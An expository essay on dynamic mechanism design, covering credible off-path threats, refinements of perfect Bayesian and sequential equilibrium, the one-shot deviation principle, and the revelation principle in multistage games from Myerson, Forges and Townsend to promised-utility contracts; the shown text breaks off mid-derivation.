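# Dynamic incentive compatibility: how off-path deviations limit what a principal can implement over many periods

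## Mechanisms, deviations and credible threats

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. The principal designs the rules, and the agents respond to them, each in their own interest. An agent's type is what she privately knows at a given time, such as her valuation of a good or her cost of producing it. The rules make up the mechanism, which determines allocations, payments and recommendations from the history of messages and observations. Auctions and rental contracts with an option to renew are both examples of mechanisms.

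In a dynamic mechanism, the relationship lasts for several periods and types change along the way. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) gives gym memberships and mobile phone contracts as everyday examples. The customer knows what the service is worth to her today but can only guess what it will be worth next year, and the seller wants a menu of contracts that sorts customers by both their current value and their expectations of future value. An agent in such a relationship has more ways to cheat than a buyer in a single sale, because she can lie in any period and can also lie now to make a later lie profitable.

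In a direct mechanism, agents report only their private information and receive only an allocation or a recommended action. The mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty and obedience are each agent's best response when the others are honest and obedient. When agents take actions of their own, theorists often have a neutral mediator collect the reports and send each agent a private recommendation. In *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) assume the mediator is indifferent between all outcomes, so he can commit to any strategy.

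Commitment means that the principal fixes the rules for the whole relationship at the start and cannot revise them. Bergemann and Välimäki assume commitment throughout their survey. This assumption is strong because it lets the principal promise today to do something he will not want to do later.

Such promises mostly concern events that never happen. A history is a record of what has occurred so far. It is on the path if it has positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium, and off the path if it has probability zero. Punishments for cheating apply at off-path histories, and they deter cheating even though they are never carried out.

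### A supplier, an inspector and a fine

Take a supplier who has one order to deliver. She can work, for a payoff of 0; shirk, for a payoff of 1; or sabotage the order, for a payoff of −1. Work gives a good result. Shirking and sabotage give the same bad one, and an inspector sees the result and nothing else. After a bad result he can impose a fine that costs the supplier 2. Fining costs him 1, and it brings him 3 if there was sabotage and nothing if there was only shirking. The payoffs after a bad result, the supplier's first, are these:

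| | No fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Sabotage | −1, 0 | −3, 2 |

Sabotage is a strictly dominated action: the supplier does worse by it than by working, whatever the inspector does.

Suppose a committed principal can fine the supplier and announces a fine for every bad result. She gets 0 from working, −1 from shirking and −3 from sabotage, so she works. The cost of fining to the principal does not matter, because he is committed to it and never has to incur it. He also does not need to fine every time. If he fines with probability *p*, shirking yields 1 − 2*p*, so any *p* of at least one half is enough.

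In the next version, the inspector decides whether to fine without having committed to anything, and the supplier can no longer choose sabotage. The plan in which she works and he fines any bad result is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no player gains by deviating, judged only from the start of the game. She would lose by shirking, and he loses nothing by planning to fine because the bad result never occurs. But if a bad result did occur, he would know that she had shirked, and fining her would only lower his payoff by 1. He would therefore not fine her, and a supplier who foresees this shirks.

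The standard repair goes back to *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Applying that test requires specifying what each player believes about the game's history at every information set, meaning every point where a player must move without being able to tell certain histories apart. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a set of strategies and beliefs in which play is optimal at every information set and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule where it applies. Without sabotage, the inspector can hold only one belief after a bad result, so the threat fails, and in the only PBE the supplier shirks and the inspector does nothing about it.

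The answer changes if sabotage is possible again. Let *q* be the probability that the inspector assigns to sabotage after a bad result. Fining is then worth 3*q* − 1 to him, so he is willing to fine if *q* is at least 1/3. If the plan is for the supplier to work, a bad result has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine *q*. If the inspector believes that *q* is 1/2, his threat is credible and the supplier works. The threat was empty without the option of sabotage, and adding the option makes it credible even though sabotage is bad for the supplier in every case and she would never choose it.

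PBE permits this outcome but does not guarantee it. In another equilibrium, the supplier shirks and the inspector never fines. A bad result then occurs with positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies and sets *q* to zero. Given that belief, the inspector's best response is not to fine.

### What a player may believe after a surprise

How freely the inspector may choose *q* depends on the definition of PBE. Battigalli's slides, *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2026), state, "There is no universally accepted notion of PBE". The loosest version, weak PBE, applies Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path and leaves beliefs unrestricted everywhere else. This is too loose for most purposes because, as *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) notes, a weak PBE may not be subgame perfect. Play may then not be a Nash equilibrium in some part of the game that forms a game of its own.

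*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the best-known stricter definition. It covers finite games in which players' types are drawn independently at the start and everyone sees every later action. Beliefs about a player's type may respond only to that player's own actions, and they must treat different players' types as independent. They must also follow Bayes' rule from one stage to the next wherever it applies, even when play has already left the equilibrium path. Many authors use the name "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for games well outside that class. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) gives the Fudenberg and Tirole concept a separate label to distinguish it from the general one.

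The requirement that beliefs about a player respond only to what that player does is called "no signalling what you don't know". An example from Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, shows how much this requirement matters. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who cannot see the state picks a test of it, and a receiver sees the test and its result before deciding whether to act. Acting gives her a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and not acting gives her 0. The sender always wants her to act. His best test always reports "1" in state 1 and reports "1" half the time in state 0. After a report of "1", the receiver believes the state is 1 with probability 2/3, which makes her just willing to act, so she acts with probability 3/4 overall.

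Weak PBE also allows an equilibrium in which the sender picks a fully revealing test and the receiver acts only half the time. The sender doesn't switch to the other test because, if he did and it reported "1", the receiver would conclude that the state was certainly 0. His choice of test would then convey information about a state he had never observed. The no-signalling requirement rules out this belief, and therefore the equilibrium.

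The requirement does not restrict the inspector's belief about sabotage. The supplier knows what she did to the order, so the inspector may draw any conclusion about sabotage from a bad result. The requirement would apply if, say, a driver who had never been inside the workshop delivered the goods late. However unexpected the delay, it could not raise *q*. Most definitions of PBE include some form of the requirement, but Sugaya and Wolitzky use a permissive version, conditional probability PBE, that omits it.

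Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium restricts off-path beliefs with a single device. It supposes that every player makes small mistakes, independently at each information set, so that every history has positive probability and Bayes' rule applies everywhere. Off-path beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs computed this way as the mistakes shrink to zero. Manea (2010) explains in the lecture notes *14.126 Game Theory* that a player who cannot tell two situations apart is equally likely to slip in either, so the slip reveals nothing about which of them she was in. The same device forces two inspectors who see the same bad result to hold the same *q*. Manea reports the objection that different people have no obvious reason to share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about one another's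 strategies, and assuming that they agree about mistakes is similar.

In the supplier example, this device allows any value of *q*, the probability that a bad result came from sabotage. Suppose the supplier intends to work but slips into shirking and into sabotage with probability ε each. Then *q* is 1/2, however small ε is. If she slips into sabotage half as often as into shirking, *q* is exactly 1/3, and other ratios give every other value. So the working supplier and the credible fine form a sequential equilibrium as well as a PBE.

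Under careful definitions, such as the version of PBE in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), every sequential equilibrium is a PBE and every PBE is subgame perfect, but the reverse does not hold in either case. Manea concludes from the confusion over PBE that sequential equilibrium is the better concept. Watson observes that applied economists rarely use it because constructing the sequences of mistakes is laborious, some applications call for a wider range of beliefs than it allows, and it is undefined for games with infinitely many actions, which include many contracting models. A claim that some outcome arises "in PBE" therefore means little unless the reader knows which conditions the author placed on beliefs.

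### The case against believing in sabotage

The inspector's threat works only because, after a bad result, he would assign a probability of at least 1/3 to sabotage, which no sensible supplier would choose. One could object that he should instead conclude that the supplier shirked, since shirking could have benefited her if he had let it pass, while sabotage could not.

Ray (2006), in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, traces the disagreement to how one interprets deviations. Sequential equilibrium treats every deviation as an error with no strategic meaning. If deviations are read as choices, one can ask who could have hoped to gain from them. The intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps makes this question a formal test for games in which one player has a private type and moves first. In Ray's example, that player is either wimpy or surly and orders breakfast in front of a bully. Wimps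 prefer quiche, surly types prefer beer, neither wants a fight, and the bully wants to fight only wimps. In one sequential equilibrium, both types order quiche because the bully would believe a beer drinker was a wimp with probability at least 1/2, and would fight him. But the wimp already gets quiche and avoids a fight in that equilibrium, so ordering beer could only make him worse off. If the bully therefore rules out wimps when he sees someone order beer, he won't fight, so the surly type switches to beer and the equilibrium fails.

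The same reasoning, applied to actions instead of types, rules out the fine. Sabotage gives the supplier at most −1 when she could have had 0, so the inspector dismisses that possibility, concludes that she shirked, and does not fine her. Proper equilibrium, a refinement by Roger Myerson that Manea also covers, rules out the fine too, but still treats deviations as mistakes. It requires worse mistakes to be vanishingly rare compared with better ones. Since sabotage always leaves the supplier 2 worse off than shirking, *q* must go to zero. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium allows the fine because it requires only that strategies remain optimal against some small mistakes.

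The strategic reading also has problems. Its general form is forward induction, which means inferring from a player's surprising move what she must be planning next. Ray describes a coordination game with one equilibrium that pays player 1 three dollars and another that pays her one. Before play begins, she can publicly burn a dollar. Burning makes sense only if she expects the three-dollar equilibrium, so player 2 should go along with it, and she nets two dollars. But then *not* burning must mean that she expects more than two, so she gets three dollars without burning anything, just because she had the option. Ray calls this "a bit disturbing" and advises care. Forward induction also does not always rule out dominated strategies. In *Strong Forward Induction*, Zheng (2017) points out that Govindan and Wilson's definition can still make a dominated strategy seem more likely than the strategies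 that dominate it.

The objection is strong in the supplier's case, because a motive for shirking is easy to find, but it is not conclusive. If bad results come from confusion rather than calculation, it is reasonable to guess that the two misdeeds are equally likely, and equal odds are more than the inspector needs. Most work on mechanisms with several agents uses PBE or sequential equilibrium, and both allow this belief. Sugaya and Wolitzky's opening example depends on one player being willing to believe that another took a strictly dominated action. They exclude only codominated actions, which no belief can justify given what a player knows and the assumption that nobody takes such actions later.

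### Checking one deviation at a time

An agent who deals with a principal for ten periods has too many possible plans to compare each one with honesty. The one-shot deviation principle makes this unnecessary, because a strategy is optimal if, at every point in the game, the player cannot gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. To prove it, suppose that another plan beats the strategy. If the distant future matters little enough, a finite number of departures already produces a gain. After the last departure, the player returns to the original strategy, so that departure is a one-shot deviation and, by assumption, does not help. Removing it therefore preserves the gain and makes the previous departure the last one. Repeating this leaves a single departure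 that yields a gain, which contradicts the assumption.

Ray's proof uses two conditions. Payoffs must be consistent over time, meaning that if one path is better than another as a whole, it is also better when counted from the point where the two diverge. Payoffs must also be continuous, so that what happens far enough ahead makes almost no difference to them. Games that end after finitely many moves meet both conditions, and so do infinite games with discounting and payoffs that add up across periods. Continuity can fail in other infinite games, such as one in which a supplier gets a prize for working every day forever and nothing if she misses a day. If her strategy is never to work, switching to work for one day or a thousand gains her nothing. She gains only by working every day forever, so checking single-day deviations will not show that she has a better strategy.

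When players cannot see everything, the principle also requires some restriction on beliefs. In an example with payoffs borrowed from a game in Battigalli's slides, the inspector faces a different choice after a bad result. He can close the file and receive 1, or open a hearing and then charge the supplier with either shirking or sabotage, receiving 3 if the charge is correct and 0 if it is not. On seeing the bad result he is certain of sabotage, but once a hearing opened he would be certain of shirking. He plans to close the file and, if a hearing opened anyway, to charge shirking. At each step, he expects no gain from changing that step alone. Under his initial belief, opening a hearing and charging shirking would earn him 0, and once in the hearing he would think that charge correct. Yet under that same initial belief, he could receive 3 by changing both steps, opening the hearing and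 charging sabotage.

The problem is that the inspector's belief changed when he opened the hearing, even though this was his own act and gave him no new information. Weak PBE allows such changes, but Battigalli's definition of PBE forbids them, and the one-shot principle holds under his definition. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth showed in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* that a weak consistency condition is sufficient for the principle to hold. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) weakened it further, to a condition that is both sufficient and necessary.

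The one-shot deviation principle is easy to misuse in mechanism design. It requires checking single deviations at every history, including those that follow a lie. Checking only single lies by agents who have been honest so far does not rule out a lie followed by another lie, unless honesty is still optimal for an agent who has already lied.

### The deviator's next move and the observer's belief

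Suppose the supplier delivers two orders instead of one, and she shirks on the first when the plan was to work. When she chooses what to do with the second order, she knows that she shirked. A Nash equilibrium may prescribe a suboptimal action for her at that point, but Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that one can replace a player's strategy after her own deviation with an optimal one without changing the other players' incentives on the path. The principal's difficulty is one of calculation, because the mechanism must deter the first shirk together with its most profitable follow-up, perhaps a second misdeed that hides the first. Nash equilibrium already accounts for such joint deviations.

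The inspector's response to a bad result cannot be fixed in this way. The supplier works only because of the fine. If the inspector instead did what he would prefer on suspecting mere shirking, she would shirk and the intended outcome would be lost. The fine is credible only if, after a bad result, he believes something that makes him want to impose it. Whether a suitable belief exists depends on what he can observe, what else the supplier might have done, and how strictly the equilibrium concept restricts beliefs after unexpected events. This problem does not arise when a committed principal faces a single agent, because there is no other player to be surprised. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in finite games of this kind, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

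## The revelation principle reaches games of many periods, 1979 to 1988

A principal has to pick a mechanism before he can ask which deviations it deters, and he has endless options. He could hold an auction with five rounds of bidding, or ask agents questions that seem unrelated to their types. The revelation principle lets him search among direct mechanisms alone. If agents can reach an outcome in an equilibrium of some mechanism, they can also reach it in a direct mechanism where honesty and obedience are an equilibrium.

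Several economists found the revelation principle at about the same time. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) lists five papers from 1977 to 1981, including his own from 1979. He credits the pivotal step to Leo Hurwicz, who introduced the concept of incentive compatibility in 1972.

### Honesty and obedience in a single period

Suppose first that agents have private information but take no actions of their own. A rule *y* turns their reports into an allocation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) write the condition for honesty as an inequality, which must hold for every agent *i*, every true type θᵢ and every false report θ̂ᵢ:

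E[ Uᵢ(y(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ ] ≥ E[ Uᵢ(y(θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ ]

θ₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' types, which agent *i* expects them to report truthfully. The left side is her expected payoff from honesty, and the right side is her expected payoff from the lie.

In an example from Myerson's lecture, an object is worth $0 or $80 to a seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer, with equal and independent chances. A mediator proposes that they trade at the midpoint of their reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller with a value of $0 who reports it truthfully gets $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, and so expects $30. The plan is not incentive compatible, because if he claims $80 instead, he sells at $90 half the time and expects $45.

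It still has equilibria, though. In one, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so they trade at $90 if the buyer's value is $100 and otherwise don't trade. The mediator can produce the same result without any lying if he ignores the seller's report and offers the buyer a price of $90, as if the seller had claimed $80. The seller then has nothing to gain by lying, and the buyer faces the same choice as before.

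The general proof works the same way, and Myerson extended it in 1982 to agents who also take hidden actions. Each agent confidentially tells the mediator her type. The mediator works out what every agent would have reported in the old mechanism, including any lies, and what the old mechanism would have told each of them in reply. He then recommends to each agent the action she would have taken after that reply, even if it would have been disobedient. If an agent could gain by deceiving or disobeying this mediator, she could also have gained in the old mechanism by departing from her own strategy, which is impossible because the agents' strategies there were an equilibrium.

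Myerson's repaired trading plan depends on the mediator keeping reports confidential. The mediator recommends a sale only five times in six when exactly one side is eager to trade, at $20 if that side is the seller and $80 if it is the buyer. The seller with a value of $0 then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no incentive to lie. But if he heard the buyer report $100 before he made his own report, he would get $50 by being honest and $66.67 on average by claiming a value of $80.

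Recommendations need the same protection. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, adapts a game from Robert Aumann in which each player has two actions and neither has private information. The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

| | x₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| y₁ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The players can get 3 each on average by tossing a coin between the two equilibria (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). A mediator can raise this to 3.33 by picking (x₁, x₂), (y₁, x₂) or (y₁, y₂) with probability one third each and telling each player only her own action. When player 1 is told to play y₁, she thinks player 2 is equally likely to have been told x₂ or y₂. She expects 2.5 from either of her actions, so she is willing to obey. If she knew that player 2 had been told x₂, she would switch to x₁ and get 5 instead of 4.

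The argument assumes a single principal. With several, an equilibrium among the principals may not exist. Myerson met this problem in 1982, and *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) returns to it with a relaxation of equilibrium different from his. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, show that competing principals can gain by privately telling different agents different things about how their mechanisms work. These disclosures support outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot.

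### Forges and the personal mediator

In a relationship of many periods, an agent reports repeatedly, and her response to one recommendation may affect what she learns next. In *An approach to communication equilibria*, Forges (1986) showed that the revelation principle still holds if the solution concept is Nash equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain why by giving each agent a "personal mediator".

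In any Nash equilibrium of any mechanism, however elaborate its messages, each agent could hire a clerk. Every period she would tell him her last action and what she has just learned. He would send the central mediator the message her equilibrium strategy prescribes, read the reply, and tell her which action the strategy prescribes next. She would have no reason to deceive him, because she writes his instructions and could change them if she wanted him to send a different message.

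All the clerks then move into the central mediator's office, and their instructions are fixed. From the outside, this office is a direct mechanism, in which agents report their private information and receive recommended actions. An agent can still lie to her clerk or ignore his advice. But she could have achieved the same result as any lie in the old mechanism by instructing her clerk to act as if the lie were true. So if agents could not gain by deviating in the old mechanism, they still cannot.

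The direct mechanism also removes some deviations. Suppose that in the original mechanism a seller could name any price at any time. In the direct mechanism, he can only choose among the ways of bargaining that the equilibrium assigns to some type of seller, so he cannot open with a price that no type would name.

Sugaya and Wolitzky call Forges's proof "convincing but informal" and give a formal one. For each deviation in the direct mechanism, they construct a deviation in the original that produces the same distribution of outcomes. The agent privately picks the false report she would have made and sends the message her strategy prescribes for it. She then works out the recommendation she would have received in the direct mechanism and acts on it as the deviation requires. The reasoning carries over to other forms of mediated play. *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms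 for Linear Correlated Equilibria in General* (2023) proves a revelation principle for a case where the game does not fix when a player communicates with the mediator.

Nash equilibrium allows empty threats like the inspector's, so Forges's theorem identifies only the outcomes the principal can achieve when threats need not be credible.

### Myerson's multistage game

In Myerson's (1986) *Multistage Games with Communication*, each period has four steps. Each player receives a private signal, whose probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each player then sends the mediator a report, the mediator sends each player a private message, and each player takes an action. Players communicate only through the mediator, and the numbers of periods, signals and actions are all finite. With direct communication, a player reports her last action and her newest signal, and the mediator's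 message recommends an action.

The mediator follows a plan that specifies his recommendations for every possible sequence of reports. He may choose the plan at random before play begins. The players know the probability of each plan but not which one he chose, so a player who receives a recommendation learns something about the mediator's plan.

A communication equilibrium requires only that no player expects, at the outset, to gain by manipulating her reports or actions. To test threats, Myerson also needed beliefs for events that should never happen. Bayes' rule cannot supply them, because it involves dividing by the probability of the event, which is zero. He started instead from a conditional probability system. This is a function μ that gives a probability distribution for every non-empty event *C* one might learn of, however unlikely, and that satisfies

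μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) × μ(B | C) whenever A ⊆ B ⊆ C and B is not empty.

In the supplier example, let *C* be everything she might do, *B* a bad result and *A* sabotage. If she is supposed to work, μ(B | C) and μ(A | C) are both zero, so the equation holds for any value of μ(A | B). The inspector may therefore hold any belief when he first sees the bad result, but that belief limits his later ones. Suppose he puts 1/2 on shirking, 1/4 on a cut drive belt and 1/4 on sand in the gears, and then finds that there was no sand. Under the formula, he must then put 1/3 on the cut belt, because 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

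Myerson proved that the conditional probability systems are exactly the limits of beliefs computed by Bayes' rule from distributions that give every event positive probability. Kreps and Wilson had used a similar limit but required each player's mistakes to be independent. Myerson did not require independence, so his players can believe that several mistakes have a common cause.

His players also hold beliefs about both the history of play and the mediator's plan. A player who receives a recommendation that should never have come can conclude that the mediator had drawn an unlikely plan from the start, which theorists describe by saying that the mediator can tremble. In *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication*, the mediator cannot tremble, so a player who gets an unexpected message has to believe that another player deviated.

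A mediator who trembles might recommend sabotage by mistake. The supplier would refuse, so players would not obey every recommendation they could receive. Myerson therefore restricted the mediator to a "mediation range", which lists the recommendations permitted for each player given the record of her exchanges with the mediator. The mediator stays within this list even when he trembles.

A sequential communication equilibrium combines a lottery over plans, a mediation range and a conditional probability system. At every point in the game, a player who has reported honestly so far and received only permitted recommendations must not expect to gain by any change in her later reports and actions. This requirement covers players who disobeyed a recommendation and then admitted it, but Myerson did not impose it on players who have lied. Each honest player also assumes that the others have been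 honest with the mediator and that everybody will be honest and obedient from now on. She can therefore believe that others have disobeyed only if she also believes they reported it to the mediator.

### Actions that no belief can justify

Searching through all the conditional probability systems for one that supports a threat would be tedious. Myerson avoided this search by identifying the actions that could never be part of such an equilibrium, which are called codominated actions.

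An action is codominated if it appears on at least one list that passes the following test. The list assigns a set of actions to each player at each point in the game. In every period, the test applies to every lottery over the mediator's plans and past histories under which he might recommend a listed action now but will never recommend one later. Under each such lottery, some player who has just been told to take a listed action must be able to gain by deviating.

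The test rules out actions jointly, hence the prefix "co-". Suppose two inspectors decide at the same moment whether to fine. The junior would fine only if he thought the senior was fining too, and the senior would never fine. A list containing only the junior's fine fails the test, because the junior would obey a lottery that recommends fines to both. A list containing both fines passes, because the senior disobeys if the mediator recommends his fine, and the junior disobeys if the mediator recommends only the junior's.

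To justify an action, a player may suppose that someone has already taken a codominated action, but not that anyone will take one in the future.

The sets can also be computed by working backwards, with a procedure that Sugaya and Wolitzky spell out:

1. Start in the last period with no action yet justified.
2. Look for lotteries over plans and past histories under which every player is willing to follow the recommendation she receives. Mark every action recommended under such a lottery as justified.
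3. Search again, but stop checking the obedience of players who are told to take actions already marked. Those players can attribute the recommendation to the earlier lottery and treat the new one as vastly less likely. Mark any further actions that this justifies, and repeat until a round adds nothing. Whatever remains unmarked is codominated.
4. Go back one period and repeat the process, using only plans that never recommend a codominated action later on.

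Because the game is finite, the procedure ends.

### The theorem, and the supplier again

Myerson proved that a communication equilibrium is sequential if and only if it never uses codominated actions. This restriction also covers off-path histories, so the mediator cannot use a codominated action as a threat.

One direction is fairly simple. If a player is willing to follow a recommendation, the belief that makes her willing also justifies the action, so the action is not codominated. For the converse, Myerson constructed an auxiliary equilibrium in which the mediator might, through trembles, recommend any justified action at any history, and the players' beliefs make them willing to comply. He then mixed this equilibrium with the one he wanted to support and let the auxiliary equilibrium's weight shrink to zero. Players assume they are in the intended equilibrium until something unexpected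 happens. They then conclude that they were in the auxiliary one from the start, and they still obey.

The theorem lets a principal do a calculation instead of constructing beliefs. He computes the codominated actions, deletes them from the game, and finds the lotteries over plans under which honesty and obedience form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Each incentive constraint compares two expected payoffs that are linear in the probabilities of the plans, so the solutions form a region bounded by finitely many flat faces. Myerson also proved that the deletion never makes an incentive constraint easier to satisfy, because a player who can gain by deviating can also gain by some deviation that avoids codominated actions.

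In the supplier's game without sabotage, the calculation starts with the inspector, who moves last. A bad result can only mean shirking, so fining lowers his payoff by 1 whichever plan the mediator has drawn, and the fine is therefore codominated. In every remaining plan, he lets a bad result pass. If the mediator tells the supplier to work, she gets 0 by obeying and 1 by shirking, so work is also codominated. The only outcome left is that she shirks and he does nothing.

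When the supplier can sabotage the order, the inspector's options of fining her and letting the result pass both survive. The fine is justified after a history in which she sabotaged the order, and letting the result pass is justified after one in which she shirked. In the first period, working is justified if the plan includes the fine, and shirking is justified if it does not. Sabotage is codominated because working is better for her under every plan.

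The principal deletes sabotage and keeps the rest. Four plans matter now. Let *a* be the probability of the plan "work, and fine any bad result", *b* that of "work, and let it pass", *c* that of "shirk, and let it pass" and *d* that of "shirk, and fine". The constraints are:

- A supplier told to work must not prefer shirking, which would bring her −1 under the first plan and 1 under the second, so *b* ≤ *a*.
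- A supplier told to shirk must not prefer working, so *d* ≤ *c*.
- An inspector told to fine must be willing to do it. If everyone obeys, he hears this only under the fourth plan, where it costs him 1, so *d* = 0.

The four probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The supplier works with probability *a* + *b*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the principal wants her to work for certain, he sets *c* to zero and *a* to at least one half, the same minimum he would need if he could commit to the fines himself.

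The principal computes the codominated actions once, in the original game, where sabotage is possible. The fine therefore survives, although it is codominated in the game that remains after sabotage is deleted. Repeating the calculation on this reduced game gives a stricter concept, which Myerson called predominant communication equilibrium and proved always to exist. Here the second round removes the fine and then work, and the supplier shirks. The dispute over whether an inspector may believe in sabotage thus becomes a choice between deleting codominated actions once and deleting them until none remain. Myerson's main theorem concerns a single round, which leaves the threat of the fine in place.

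### Townsend lets agents take back a lie

Myerson compared honesty with every alternative plan for the rest of the game, including plans with several lies. He had to, because each report in his direct mechanism covers only the player's latest action and signal, so she cannot correct an earlier lie. If a supplier falsely reports a broken machine in the first period, the mediator keeps treating her as someone with a broken machine, and her best report in the second period may well be another lie that fits the first. Comparing honesty only with single lies would mean assuming that she reports honestly after the first lie, when honesty may no longer be in her interest.

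In 1988, Townsend's *Information Constrained Insurance* offered another solution. In his model, two agents share a fixed amount of a consumption good at each of two dates. At each date, each agent privately learns how much she currently values consumption. A pre-programmed computer receives the agents' messages and allots the good, sometimes by lottery. The agents take no hidden actions and never have to interpret an event of probability zero, so the only difficulty is working out what an agent who lied at the first date will report at the second.

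Townsend has each agent announce her current shock at the first date and both shocks at the second, when she may contradict her first announcement. To show that this doesn't reduce the set of outcomes that can be implemented, he starts from an equilibrium of an arbitrary mechanism and programs a computer with the agents' strategies. At the first date, the computer takes the announced shock and privately draws the message that an agent with that shock would have sent. At the second, it takes the two announced shocks and draws the message that an agent with those shocks would have sent, given the message already drawn and the goods already received.

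An agent who lied at the first date still does best by being honest at the second. Her old strategy was optimal at the second date after every first message, including one she would not normally have sent. If she announces her true shocks, the computer carries out that strategy for her. The first-date constraint therefore only has to compare honesty with a single lie followed by the truth, so it is enough to check one-shot deviations.

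Townsend's form can require far fewer constraints than the joint-deviation test. Suppose there are two possible shocks at each date and ten possible allotments at the first. Given her first shock, an agent can make either of two first announcements. She then needs a second announcement for each of the twenty combinations of new shock and allotment. That makes 2 × 2²⁰ complete plans, or about two million, and the joint-deviation test compares the honest plan with all the others. In Townsend's form, the same agent faces 120 constraints at the second date and one at the first. However, the principal must also specify what happens to agents who contradict themselves, which adds unknowns.

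The two forms lead to the same outcomes. Townsend showed that the second announcement of the first shock is redundant if it must match the original one. Dropping it leaves a mechanism with single announcements and joint-deviation constraints, the form Myerson had suggested. Sugaya and Wolitzky confirm for their more general games that letting players confess earlier lies does not enlarge the set of implementable outcomes.

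Townsend also computed an example that shows why the mediator should hide agents' announcements from each other. Only agent *a* has a private shock at the first date and only agent *b* at the second, and there are ten units to share each time. If *a* has announced a low shock and *b* does not know it, *b* receives 5.25 units at the second date when his own shock is low and 8 when it is high. If *a*'s announcement is public, *b* gets a flat 7.5 and loses his insurance. If he were offered the 5.25 and 8 units knowing that *a* had announced a low shock, he would always claim a high one and take the 8. When he is unsure, he must consider that *a* may have announced a high shock, in which case the same claim would give him a lottery. To keep him unsure, the mediator randomises at the first date, so that the division of goods that follows a low announcement sometimes follows a high one too.

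### What remained unproved

Myerson had shown which outcomes arise in sequential communication equilibria, but his definition covers only direct mechanisms in which players are honest. It does not require players to behave optimally after lying, and it assumes that honest players never suspect others of lying. He argued that none of these restrictions should matter. If some mechanism had players lying to the mediator after a surprise, an equivalent one could have them tell the truth and have the mediator act as though they had lied. The one-period proof uses the same reasoning, but Myerson did not prove that it extends to beliefs off the equilibrium path. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved this in 2021, using their permissive version of PBE.

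In the meantime, applied work relied on the result anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the usual practice as citing Myerson's paper and restricting attention to direct mechanisms "without quite claiming that this is without loss of generality". The 1986 papers left open the separate question of whether the principle also holds under sequential equilibrium, where mistakes are independent.

Townsend noted a different kind of limitation. The revelation principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but the same mechanism may have other equilibria in which agents lie, and the proof does not ensure that agents will play the honest one. In the example of the seller and buyer, the seller's report changes nothing under the plan that offers every buyer a price of $90, so it is also an equilibrium for him to claim $80 when the object is worth nothing to him. That lie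 is harmless, but in other mechanisms a dishonest equilibrium can lead to an allocation that the principal never intended.

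## Promised utility and the agent who has already lied, from 1987

Townsend's insurance contract had two dates. If a contract instead runs for forty years and the agent has one of two incomes each year, there are about a trillion possible records of her reports by the end, and a direct mechanism must specify a payment for each. In 1987 Edward Green, and separately Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava, published a way to avoid this by replacing the record with promised utility, the expected future payoff that the principal owes the agent. Green used it for agents with hidden incomes, and Spear and Srivastava used it for agents with hidden actions. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall extended the work on hidden incomes in 1990.

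They argue that two records that leave the principal owing the agent the same amount also leave him with the same problem. If the contract treated them differently, he could use the cheaper continuation after both without changing what the agent expected at any earlier date. So the only thing he needs to know from the record is how much he owes her.

### The recursion when income is independent over time

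A risk-neutral principal insures a risk-averse agent against swings in her income. Each year her income, which only she sees, takes one of the values ω₁ < ω₂ < … < ω_d, with probabilities f₁, …, f_d that do not depend on the past. If her income is ωᵢ and she reports ωⱼ, she receives a transfer cⱼ, which may be negative, and consumes ωᵢ + cⱼ. Her utility from consumption is U, and both parties discount the next year by a factor α. She can understate her income but not overstate it. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, justify this common assumption by supposing that she must deposit the income she reports in an account the principal can see.

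At the start of a year, the contract promises her utility *v*. For each possible report, the principal chooses a transfer cᵢ and a new promise wᵢ for the start of the next year. His choices must satisfy two constraints.

Promise-keeping: v = Σᵢ fᵢ [ U(ωᵢ + cᵢ) + α wᵢ ]

Truth-telling: U(ωᵢ + cᵢ) + α wᵢ ≥ U(ωᵢ + cⱼ) + α wⱼ, for every i and every j < i

Subject to these, he minimises his expected cost:

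P(v) = min Σᵢ fᵢ [ cᵢ + α P(wᵢ) ]

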